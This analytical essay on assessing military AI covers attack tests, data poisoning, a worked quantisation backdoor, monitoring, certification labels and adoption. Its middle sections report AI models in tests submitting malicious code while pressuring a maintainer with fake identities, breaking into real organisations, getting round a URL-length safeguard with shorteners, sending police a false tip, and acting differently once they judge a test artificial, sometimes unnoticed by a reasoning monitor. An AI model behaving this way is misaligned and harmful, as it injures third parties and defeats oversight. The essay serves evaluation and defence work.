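| Attack test on the model | Optional; tests of autonomous weapons must include realistic countermeasures | Must analyse misleading inputs; method open | Must verify protective measures; method open | Measures where appropriate; no set test | Only in general terms |
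| Mathematical proof | Not required | Not required | Accepted, not required | Not required | No |
| Backdoor scan of the finished model | Not required | Must analyse poisoning; no scan specified | Not required | Measures to detect poisoning where appropriate; no scan specified | No |
| Supply-chain evidence | History of training data | Origin of all training and test data | Traceable data | Origin of data | Yes |
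| Independent assessor | Yes, for cyber tests | Separate team to verify the model | Yes, the regulator | For some systems only | Yes |
| Numerical pass mark for security | None | None | None | None | No |

None of the regimes appears to require a proof, a backdoor scan or a fixed score for resistance to attack. The first two omissions are easy to defend, because proof isn't feasible for large networks and a compulsory scan could lead officials to believe that a clean result rules out a backdoor. The authorities put more weight on the origin of the data, which is reasonable when inspection is unreliable.

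Without a minimum score, an official under pressure can approve almost anything. But a rule such as "robust accuracy of at least 70%" would be easy to cheat, because the supplier could use a weak attack or allow only tiny changes to the picture. The regulator would also have to specify the attacks, the limit on changes to the picture, the software settings and the time allowed, and then update them whenever someone invented a better attack.

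Regulators could instead set a standard of effort. For example, a rule might require three independent specialists with full access to spend four weeks attacking the finished model, and require the buyer to state in advance how many hidden trucks would lead it to reject the model. Each buyer could choose a different number, but none could change it after seeing the result. A buyer could still make a bad decision under this rule, but would find it harder to hide.

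CDAO's testers list "how much test is enough?" among the questions that AI makes harder. Test findings can support a sound decision, but current rules leave the amount of testing mostly to the people running each programme. An official can therefore comply with the rules without having enough evidence for such a decision.

### The argument for speed

The strongest opponents of lengthy assessment are people who want the technology in use. In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He listed authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute.

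The board may be able to waive many of the requirements in Directive 3000.09 and the manuals on AI testing and cyber testing, because these are the department's own policy. Congress has written some operational testing into law, and the board can't waive that. Hegseth also wants suppliers to make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. Four weeks of attacks by independent testers would take up almost all of that time, unless the supplier gave them the model before release.

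Hegseth sees military AI as a race in which the side that learns faster wins, and he wants operators to try new systems and give feedback within days. Delay can cost lives too. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Stanley (2026), in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, presents Operation Epic Fury as evidence from a real war. He considers it settled that AI-enabled warfare works and says the question now is how to extend it to more than three million users.

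A rough calculation shows when delay is worth it. Testing reduces expected losses if

$$P(\text{bad}) \times c \times L > w \times d$$

where $P(\text{bad})$ is the chance that the model is bad, $c$ is the share of bad models that testing catches, $L$ is the expected loss from using a bad one, $w$ is the number of weeks of delay and $d$ is the loss per week without the system. Suppose that 10% of models are bad, testing catches 80% of them and takes eight weeks, and the army loses 0.2 convoys a week that the drone would have saved. Testing is then worthwhile only if a bad model would cost more than 20 convoys.

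Shortening the test to two weeks reduces this figure to five convoys, if the shorter test catches as many bad models. If it catches only 10% of them, even a two-week delay is worthwhile only if a bad model would lose more than 40 convoys. So Hegseth is right that a slow test can do more harm than good, particularly if it rarely finds anything. But he gives no figures for how long testing delays systems or how much harm the delay does, and his rule can't be right for every system, because $L$ is very different for a program that drafts routine emails and a drone that clears a road for convoys.

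Feedback from operators, his preferred source of evidence, quickly reveals that a program is slow or often wrong, but it won't reveal a backdoor that the enemy hasn't used yet. The memorandum makes measures of usage and mission impact the main basis for future funding, and a backdoored model could score well on both. Epic Fury shows that AI was useful in one campaign, but this is weaker evidence that it can withstand an enemy who attacks the models.

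Test specialists accept much of the demand for speed. In a September guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends testing continuously during development, using simulation and certifying a system for one task at a time. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says it is investing in automated tools to shorten testing while keeping standards high. CDAO's testers add that test results are useful for deciding both whether to field a system and which data developers should collect next.

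Some specialists argue that poor assurance itself delays adoption. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of many military AI systems partly to uncertainty about testing, assurance and requirements. If so, removing the requirements might leave officials just as hesitant, while clear ones could help them decide faster. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief takes a similar view, rejecting attempts to "slow-roll AI into irrelevance" and calling for tests against poisoned documents and prompt injection before agencies expand their use of AI. These claims are plausible, but their supporters have a professional interest in testing and offer no measurements of the time it saves.

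Both sides also want to reuse earlier work. Hegseth calls for faster reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's authorisation. That saves time when the system and its use are the same. If one unit approved the drone for spotting trucks on a guarded training range, a second unit that wants to use it near an enemy can reuse the software inspection, but not the conclusion that the drone is safe to rely on, because the original case was about a different environment.

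Approval can also come in stages. The army could start using the drone after two weeks of tests but keep sending the scout car, so that soldiers gain experience and a missed truck does less harm. Meanwhile, independent specialists could continue to attack the network. The official would approve the drone for use without the scout car only if the specialists' results met a limit she had set beforehand. This gives Hegseth most of the learning he wants and delays only the riskiest use. It works only if the army keeps sending the car until the specialists have finished.

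## When a result from before deployment stops holding

After the specialists test the drone's network, winter comes, the supplier sends a new version, an engineer compresses the network to save battery, and the enemy learns which trucks the drone misses. Any of these changes could violate Premise 4, that an assessment's findings still hold when the system is in use. Each finding describes a particular model in a particular setting, under the attacks the testers tried, so it can stop holding even if the testers made no mistakes.

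### A different setting

The National Academies warn that the data a model receives often drifts slowly away from its training data, as when the landscape in satellite images changes over the years. Performance then falls without any single noticeable event. Models also can't reliably detect that an input is unlike anything in their training data, so they give an answer anyway.

A change of setting can weaken security even if ordinary accuracy stays the same. The linear truck detector gave one truck a score of 0.4, and an attacker could hide it by changing every pixel by about one shade. If haze lowers the score to 0.1, the detector still reports the truck because the score is above zero, but the attacker needs to change only a quarter of the pixels by that amount. An army that checks only whether the drone still finds trucks in haze would miss this weakness.

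In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audit of its language model Claude Mythos 5 gave no warning of how badly the model could behave in one kind of hacking exercise. The exercise mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet, and it could not be solved within the permitted scope. When Anthropic rebuilt such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The audit may have been accurate about the situations it covered, but it had never included this combination.

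### A different model

Retraining adjusts all or many of a network's weights, so the new version can fail on different inputs even if its overall score is the same. Suppose the old and new versions of the drone's network each miss 50 of the same 1,000 trucks, but have only 20 misses in common. Both versions find 95% of the trucks, but the new one misses 30 that the old one found. If those 30 are all flatbeds, the enemy can use flatbeds to avoid detection.

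The old test pictures may also overstate how well the network performs if the supplier has since trained it on them. Testers at CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, advise saving data for future use, since the first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong. Retraining on pictures from the field also makes it easier for the enemy to poison the training data, since the enemy can choose what the drone photographs.

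An old result also stops holding when an update improves the model. When Anthropic ran its rebuilt exercise on two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, they took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Nobody could have predicted the lower rate from the Mythos 5 results. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training caused the improvement, though it found no single root cause of the original problem.

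Compression changes a model without any retraining. The common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the network fits on a small chip. Vassilev and colleagues write that a quantised model inherits the original's weaknesses, and that rounding errors can make it easier to attack. They also cite research showing that an attacker can exploit widely used quantisation methods by supplying a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when the buyer compresses it.

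Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron adds up 100 weights and a hidden behaviour starts only if the total exceeds 8. A dishonest supplier sets every weight to 0.054. The total is 5.4, so testers never see the behaviour. The army then compresses the network by rounding each weight to the nearest tenth. Every 0.054 becomes 0.1, the total becomes 10, and the behaviour starts. In an ordinary network, some weights round up and others round down, so the errors mostly cancel out. Here the errors add up because the supplier chose weights that all round up.

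The drone runs a compressed version of the network, so a backdoor scan of the original file would examine a different network. The remedy is to compress the network first and test the compressed version on the drone's own chip. A supplier who sells one network for ten different chips would have to repeat this work for each chip.

### New connections and new attacks

Sometimes the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Suppose analysts used to read the drone's reports, but the army now feeds those reports straight into a program that routes convoys. A mistake that an analyst might have caught can then send trucks into an ambush. Adding a radar should make the drone harder to fool with printed patterns, but it also gives the enemy a second sensor to jam or deceive.

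Giving a language model a new tool can turn a bad answer into a harmful action. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After failing at its task, the model turned to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the attempt failed.

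Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the record. According to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The tool was the same each time, so a result for one combination of model and tool is a poor guide to another. (Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally accompany its released models.)

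New tools can also defeat an existing safeguard. Anthropic limits the length of the URLs that some of its tools will fetch, partly to block injection attacks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several models got around the limit with free URL shorteners. A tester who checked only the length limit would have found that it worked.

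Attackers learn as well, and many defences that passed their first tests have later failed against attacks adapted to them. The army's specialists had four weeks to design patterns, but the enemy can keep designing them for as long as the drone is in service. It can try 20 new patterns on its trucks and see which ones hide them from the drone. If most patterns hide one truck in ten but one hides four in ten, the enemy will put that one on every truck, and the drone's miss rate will rise even though the network has not changed.

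The National Academies expect attacks on AI to develop as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s, with rapid change at first and more comprehensive defences later. If they are right, test results will stay valid for longer once the field matures, but that doesn't help an official who has to approve a drone now.

### Why language models are harder to assess once

The drone's network performs one narrow task on each picture. A language model in an intelligence office might summarise reports and write database queries, and any document it reads could contain an attacker's instructions. Testers can't list all these uses in advance. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Such a prompt may be hard to find, but the result is a reason not to treat a clean test as permanent.

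Developers also replace these models quickly. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic's internal research and found three unreleased models. One finished training in July 2026, another in August or September, and the third in September or October (reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). Customers may receive new versions less often. But if an army wanted to use each of those three models and spent four weeks attacking it to test its security, the next model would be nearly ready when the test ended.

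Some models produce text showing that they have recognised a test, which raises the risk that they will behave differently in deployment. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this risk to malware that stays inactive in a test environment and activates on a real target. A language model doesn't need a planted trigger to behave this way. If its behaviour depends on whether the situation seems real, a test that looks artificial won't show how it behaves in real use.

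The 30% result for the two newer Claude models has this weakness. Anthropic found that the models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true of the rebuilt exercise. They might have held back on the real internet, in which case 30% overestimates the danger. But they might also have mistaken the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

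Anthropic edited the record of the original Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then ran the model again from that point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a model's written statement that it is in a simulation doesn't establish why it behaves as it does. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. An official relying on such a model needs to know which explanation is right, since only better training would be likely to improve its behaviour in real use.

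### When the test environment fails

A result can also be wrong from the start because the test wasn't what the testers thought it was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, which it began after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

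The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

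These incidents show that assessors have to secure and check their own test environments. Anthropic concedes that nobody had properly checked every route to the internet before the tests, and that watching the logs during the tests would have exposed the problem sooner. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

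In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The company also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had mostly blamed the faulty setup. It now thinks its models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

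Faulty environments make the scores doubtful as well. If a setup error keeps a model from reaching its practice target, its failure to retrieve the text may be no evidence of its level of skill. Buyers therefore need to know which of their results came from a faulty setup. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that an evaluator should be able to tell a customer months later whether its runs used a configuration that turned out to be wrong. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, which suggests that one mistake can affect several developers when they use the same testing company.

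In these incidents, Claude was the attacker, and it mostly used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Nobody fooled it with an adversarial example, poisoned its training data or planted a backdoor in it. The incidents are therefore not evidence that attacks on neural networks are common, and they don't help estimate how likely an enemy is to put a printed pattern on a truck. They give a reason to test capable models with the same precautions as any other dangerous activity, but they don't show that testing before deployment is useless.

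### Should monitoring carry most of the weight?

If results stop holding this easily, an army might do better to spend less on the first assessment and more on monitoring the system in use. Monitoring examines the model the army is actually using, on the pictures the drone is taking. CDAO's testers say that testing "cannot stop at deployment" and want it built into the software that developers use to retrain and release models. Vassilev and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of compressed models in particular.

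Drift detection compares new inputs with the test inputs. Suppose the test pictures had an average brightness of 0.50 and typically differed from it by 0.10. The average over 400 new pictures should then almost always be within about 0.01 of 0.50. If it falls to 0.45, something has changed, perhaps the season or the camera, and the army can investigate before it knows whether the network is missing trucks.

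This method is much less useful against a deliberate attack. An attacker can hide a truck from the linear detector by darkening some pixels and brightening others by the same total amount, which leaves the average brightness unchanged. Checks on individual inputs can catch some attacks, such as a picture with a strange patch, but an attacker who knows the check can design a patch to get past it.

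A simpler backup controller limits the damage when a network goes wrong. A large network might steer the drone while a small program checks each command. If a command would take the drone outside a safe region, the program takes over and flies it home. The program can be simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves. But this works only if the program detects the danger in time and a safe action is available. No simple program can find the trucks that the network missed, so the scout car is the backup for that job.

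Anthropic tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught its three main incidents. The filters that ship with one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filters that screen a programming tool's actions would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. These results are useful, but the company tested its tools on incidents it already knew about.

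The main reply is that some failures can't be undone. The malicious package was online for only an hour, but 15 systems ran it in that time. On 18 July, another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal. The police had filtered the tip out as spam, but an army can't rely on similar luck when a convoy is at risk.

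Monitoring is also slow to reveal rare failures, because nobody in the field knows the right answers. Suppose the army sends the scout car down one in ten of the roads that the drone reports as empty, and 5% of those roads have a hidden truck. The army needs about 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one truck. By then the drone will have cleared about 590 roads, roughly 30 of them wrongly. Attacking the network for a few weeks before deployment might have found the same weakness without putting a convoy at risk.

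Developers can rely mostly on monitoring when failures are visible and easy to correct, as with a program that drafts routine emails. For a drone that clears roads, the army needs both monitoring and assessment before deployment. It also has to assess the monitor before relying on it. The National Academies suggest that testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and check whether the monitor detects the failure.

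### Which changes should end an approval

An official can prepare for changes by listing in the approval the ones that void it. Different findings depend on different things, so a single change need not void all of them:

| Change | What the army must check again | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining, repair or a new version | Accuracy, attack tests, backdoor scans and proofs | Records of where the original data came from |
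| Compression or a new chip | The same tests, on the compressed network and the new chip | Records of where the data came from |
| A new sensor, or new software for an old one | Accuracy and attack tests | A backdoor scan of the unchanged weights |
| A new tool, data source or permission | The threat model and tests of the whole system | Tests of the model alone |
| A place, season or task outside the tested range | Accuracy and attack tests | Proofs, for the inputs they cover |
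| A better attack, or a drone in enemy hands | Estimates of how much effort an attack takes | Attacks that already worked, and sound proofs |
| A fault in a test tool or environment | Every result that depended on it | Results from unaffected tools |

Changes to settings belong on the list too, since raising the drone's reporting threshold can stop it from reporting some trucks even though the model's weights haven't changed. New colours on the operator's screen wouldn't affect the result of a backdoor scan, though they might affect how well people notice warnings.

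A full four-week assessment after every small change would be impractical and might discourage the army from installing security fixes. Instead, the army could run a short set of tests after each change, including the attacks that worked best before, and repeat the full assessment if any result gets worse by more than an agreed amount. It should still scan every new version of the network for backdoors. It should also repeat the full assessment at fixed intervals, in case many small changes add up or attackers have improved.

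The army can also refuse updates for a while and keep using the version it tested. It gives up improvements, but the results about the network itself remain useful for longer. The drone already checks a digital signature before it starts, so the army can sign only the file that the assessors examined. The weather and the enemy can still change, so someone still has to compare each new mission with the conditions in the approval.

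## Whether assessment changes trust and adoption

Even if the drone's assessment is thorough and its approval is up to date, an operator may refuse to use the drone or rely on it in conditions nobody tested. Premise 5 is that people respond to an assessment's findings with justified trust, and that adoption follows. Researchers have tested parts of this premise, mostly with members of the public and civilian products.

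### What people say

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey covered eight forms of assurance, and on average 83% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with some form of assurance. Agreement was highest for the right to keep one's data out of the system (86%) and lowest for assurance by an independent third party (74%), the form closest to a security assessment.

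Agreeing doesn't commit a respondent to anything, and few people would say that a safeguard makes them less willing to trust something. KPMG, which sells assurance services, partly funded the study, though the university's researchers ran it independently.

Other answers suggest that people respond more to feeling protected than to knowing what protects them. Although 83% of respondents didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their country, 43% thought the existing rules and safeguards were adequate, so at least a quarter held that view without knowing of any such law or policy. People who thought the safeguards adequate also tended to trust AI more, with a correlation of 0.67, but this doesn't show which belief came first. Someone who already likes AI may assume that the rules are good.

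### What a label does

Experiments can show whether a certificate changes people's attitudes. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate a high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and a low-stakes one, such as music recommendations. Participants rated each use before and after learning that the AI had earned a certification label. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) instead compared separate groups who read about a fictional AI system with or without a label.

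| Experiment | Participants | Scale | Effect of label on trust | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | 0 to 100 | +9.1 | +8.4 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | The same 302 | 0 to 100 | +6.6 | +4.6 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, simple label | 128 | 1 to 7 | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, detailed label | 232, in three groups | 1 to 7 | +2.63 | +2.46 |
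| De Almeida and colleagues, UK sample | 846 | 1 to 7 | +0.77 | +0.55 |

(For de Almeida and colleagues, the trust column shows trust in the system's competence.)

The largest effects come from the two smaller studies, whose participants volunteered through social media and direct messages. In the two representative samples, the label raised willingness to use the AI by about 5% to 9% of the scale's length. The estimate for the Swiss sample may still be too high, because the same people rated the AI with and without the label and could guess what the researchers hoped to see. No comparison group rated the AI twice without a label.

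A bigger problem for premise 5 is that De Almeida and colleagues' participants read about invented products, so their trust could not have depended on how good the products were. The label alone caused the increase, so the added trust was not warranted. One statement that participants rated was that the job-application system "cares about my well-being", which no assessor can certify. In the UK sample, the label raised agreement with the group of statements that included this one by about a point.

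Readers may also think that a label covers more than it does. Scharowski and colleagues used a real label, the Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria. Twelve concern security, such as encrypting data in transit. Of the 12 people the researchers interviewed, 11 indicated that the security criteria covered what they had in mind. A soldier who saw the same label on the drone might reasonably think that someone had tested it against printed patterns. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

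Studies disagree about whether certificates raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, and mentions a theory that labels have the most effect on trust in systems that people already consider moderately trustworthy. If so, a certificate would have little effect on the trust of an operator who is convinced that a drone is useless.

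The effect may also wear off with use. In an experiment summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either, and the system's reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one, which indirectly reduced their trust. The certificate did have one good effect, since users of an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. (OwnYourAI sells consulting, and its summary is partly an advertisement.)

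These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary reliability, because operators misled by a certificate correct their trust as they use the system. But using the system won't expose a backdoor that the enemy hasn't triggered yet, so operators may stay less vigilant for months without seeing any reason to change.

### What happens when people learn about weaknesses

Operators rely on a system appropriately if they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. The assessment findings that a certificate is based on might help them tell good advice from bad, but the certificate itself can't.

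One military simulation supports this. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants use an automatic identification aid to decide whether to shoot at soldiers who might be on their own side. Participants who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately than those who had to work this out for themselves. The sample was small, but the task is close to the drone operator's.

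Later experiments with other tasks are less encouraging. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) studied AI systems whose stated confidence was wrong, such as a system that reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time. In the first experiment, participants trusted an overconfident AI about as much as a well-calibrated one. In the second, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the AI was, and those with the overconfident version trusted its accuracy significantly less (p = 0.002). But people who knew about the fault rejected too much good advice, so their decisions didn't improve.

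*To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports a similar result from 234 participants. Looking for an AI system's weaknesses was meant to teach them when to rely on it. Participants who saw the weaknesses early underestimated the system and relied on it less, but did not get better at choosing which advice to follow. Giving an army's operators a list of every failure the red team found could have the same effect.

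Advice about the decision at hand may work better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The AI assistant gave reasons why its advice might be wrong when a user's trust was high, and reasons supporting its advice when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. For the drone, the equivalent might be an on-screen warning, shown to the operator only when it snows, that nobody has tested the network in snow.

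None of these experiments gave people the results of an attack test or a backdoor scan. No published experiment seems to have done that with soldiers, pilots or clinicians, so there is no direct evidence that security findings improve their decisions.

Security findings may also be harder to use than reliability figures. Suppose one road in ten has a truck on it, and the drone misses 5% of ordinary trucks and never reports one that isn't there. Then about 0.6% of the roads it reports as empty have a truck. If the enemy puts a pattern on every truck and the drone misses 60% of them, the figure rises to about 6%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the operator needs intelligence about the enemy to know which figure applies, and his commander is more likely to have it.

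An army could run the missing experiment itself by giving some units the full findings and others only the approval. It could then compare how often each group sends the scout car, both on exercises where the findings show the drone to be weak and on other exercises. If the units with the findings sent it more often only where the drone was weak, the findings would be improving their judgement. If they sent it more often on all exercises, they would just be trusting the drone less.

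### Why a certificate has to be hard for a bad supplier to get

Economists have a different reason to expect assessment to increase adoption. In 1970, George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which only the sellers know which cars are bad. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they withdraw and the average quality falls. An army that can't tell a sound neural network from a backdoored one is in a similar position and may end up buying nothing.

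Michael Spence's work on signalling suggests a way out. A good supplier can identify itself by doing something that a bad supplier would find too costly to copy. The expense alone isn't enough, because a fee of $2 million costs both of them the same. What matters is the chance of passing. If $V$ is the value of the contract, $c$ the cost of being assessed, and $p$ the chance of passing, the assessment attracts good suppliers and deters bad ones when

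$$p_{\text{bad}}\,V < c < p_{\text{good}}\,V$$

Suppose the contract is worth $10 million and the assessment costs the supplier $2 million. A good supplier with a 90% chance of passing expects to gain $7 million, while a bad one with a 10% chance expects to lose $1 million and so doesn't apply. If the test is lenient and bad suppliers pass half the time, they expect to gain $3 million and will apply. Free retests have a similar effect, because ten independent attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one pass.

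Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites' trust certificates with independent ratings of site safety, which covered problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites (5.4% compared with 2.5%), so choosing sites by the seal would have raised a visitor's risk.

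TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, so dubious sites could get its certificate, and they had the most to gain from one because visitors had no other reason to trust them. Certified sites could therefore be worse on average, even though the certificate didn't make them worse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sites are bad. If 5% of the good sites and 15% of the bad ones get a certificate, 30 of the 520 certified sites are bad. That is nearly 6%, compared with about 1.8% of the uncertified sites, and the gap can arise even if every applicant tells the truth.

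Edelman's figures need careful interpretation because TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned a site's privacy policy. A site could keep its promises about personal data and still distribute unwanted software. He also found that sites certified by BBBOnLine, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. His findings are therefore evidence against lax certificates rather than certificates in general.

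A voluntary label for AI could attract suppliers with worse systems in the same way. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted an unlabelled one less. If the unlabelled systems are better on average, the label would then steer buyers away from them. Compulsory assessment avoids this selection because every supplier has to apply, but buyers still learn little if the test is lenient.

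Assessors may have a reason to be lenient too. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* analyses a single certifier that sellers pay. A reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away weak ones, whose fees the certifier also wants. Beyond a certain point, more accuracy can reduce its profit, so it may make its certificates less informative. A rival certifier can weaken this incentive if each seller uses only one certifier, but can strengthen it if sellers collect several certificates. An army can remove much of the incentive by choosing and paying the assessor itself.

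### When assessment becomes a ritual

The sociologist Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people rather than inform them. Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they check its procedures and records, and the organisation learns to keep records that satisfy them. When something goes wrong, people tend to call for more audits instead of asking whether the earlier ones worked. The drone's supplier could likewise produce a signed form for every test even if no one had tried hard to hide a truck from the drone.

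Feffer, Sinha and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found that "red-teaming" exercises differed widely in their purpose, what the testers examined and what happened to the results. They consider red-teaming useful but warn that treating it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer.

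The label experiments partly support this criticism, since people's trust rose without any evidence about the system. Defenders of assessment reply that it can inform people if the assessors are independent, the scope is public and the system has a real chance of failing the assessment.

The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed also wanted independent auditors, with no financial ties to the companies they audit. That is harder to arrange in defence, where the specialists who can attack a neural network often depend on the same few customers and contractors. An assessor whom the army pays directly is independent of the supplier but still depends on the army, which may want the drone in service by spring.

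Publishing an assessment's scope lets readers see what the testers left out, although for a weapon those readers may need security clearance. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece argues that intelligence agencies should show they can explain when an AI system should not be trusted, and a pass result alone doesn't show this. A graded label, such as the traffic-light label Pfeuffer used in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, at least lets assessors report low trustworthiness as well as high.

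Outsiders can check whether a system had a real chance of failing its assessment even when the findings are secret, because they need only the number of passes and failures. If 10% of submitted models are bad, the chance that 50 models are all sound is about 0.5%, so an assessor who has passed all 50 has almost certainly approved a bad one. The assessor might say that suppliers fix their models before submitting them. The army could test that by secretly submitting a model with a backdoor it had planted.

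These conditions answer much of Power's criticism, but they are hard to meet. A buyer in a hurry has reason to relax each of them, because a ritual assessment costs less and never delays deployment.

### Adoption without trust

People often use systems they don't trust. In the advanced economies covered by the KPMG survey, 58% of respondents used AI regularly but only 39% trusted it. Two in three employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Convenience may explain some of this, and so may pressure, since half of the employees feared being left behind if they didn't use AI.

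In the armed forces, orders can have the same effect. In *Trust Cannot Be Coded*, Smith (2026) quotes Hegseth's aim of becoming an "AI-first warfighting force", from the Pentagon's offices to the front lines. A soldier in such a force may have little choice about which systems to use, but he can still decide how much to rely on them. If he distrusts the drone, he may recheck every road himself. The army's records would then show widespread adoption even though the drone saved no time.

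People who want faster adoption often recommend changes to staffing, leadership and culture rather than better tests. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends placing AI engineers in operational units and appointing a senior AI leader for six to ten years. A speaker quoted by MeriTalk calls adoption mainly a problem of people and culture, and wants leaders to accept more risk. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*, fighter pilots will need much more convincing before they fly with AI-piloted wingmen. In the same article, Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, says that overcoming cultural barriers takes strong support from leaders. These are judgements by people who know the institutions, not measurements, but they suggest that a good assessment would not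 be enough to secure adoption.

Assessment can still change adoption by changing what officials permit. In March 2024, Axios reported that the US House of Representatives had barred its staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot because the House's cybersecurity office judged that it might leak data to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025, House leaders announced that they would introduce Copilot with stronger data protections, which probably helped make the reversal possible. However, the concern was where data went, not attacks on the neural network.

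In 1985, US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after tests showed that it was little better than the army's existing weapons. The army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The gun had no neural network, and the tests measured performance rather than security, but the case shows that bad test results can lead someone with authority to cancel even an expensive programme.

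Comparable cases for attack tests or backdoor scans of military neural networks are hard to find. Armed forces have good reason to keep such results secret, so assessments may have stopped deployments without any public record. Claims about their effect on adoption therefore rest mostly on the word of the people who run the assessments.

In both the Copilot and the Sergeant York decisions, a few officials read the findings and had the power to refuse the system, so nobody needed to change the attitudes of thousands of users. Advocates who want assessment to affect adoption may therefore have more effect by making sure such officials see the findings than by putting a label on the drone.
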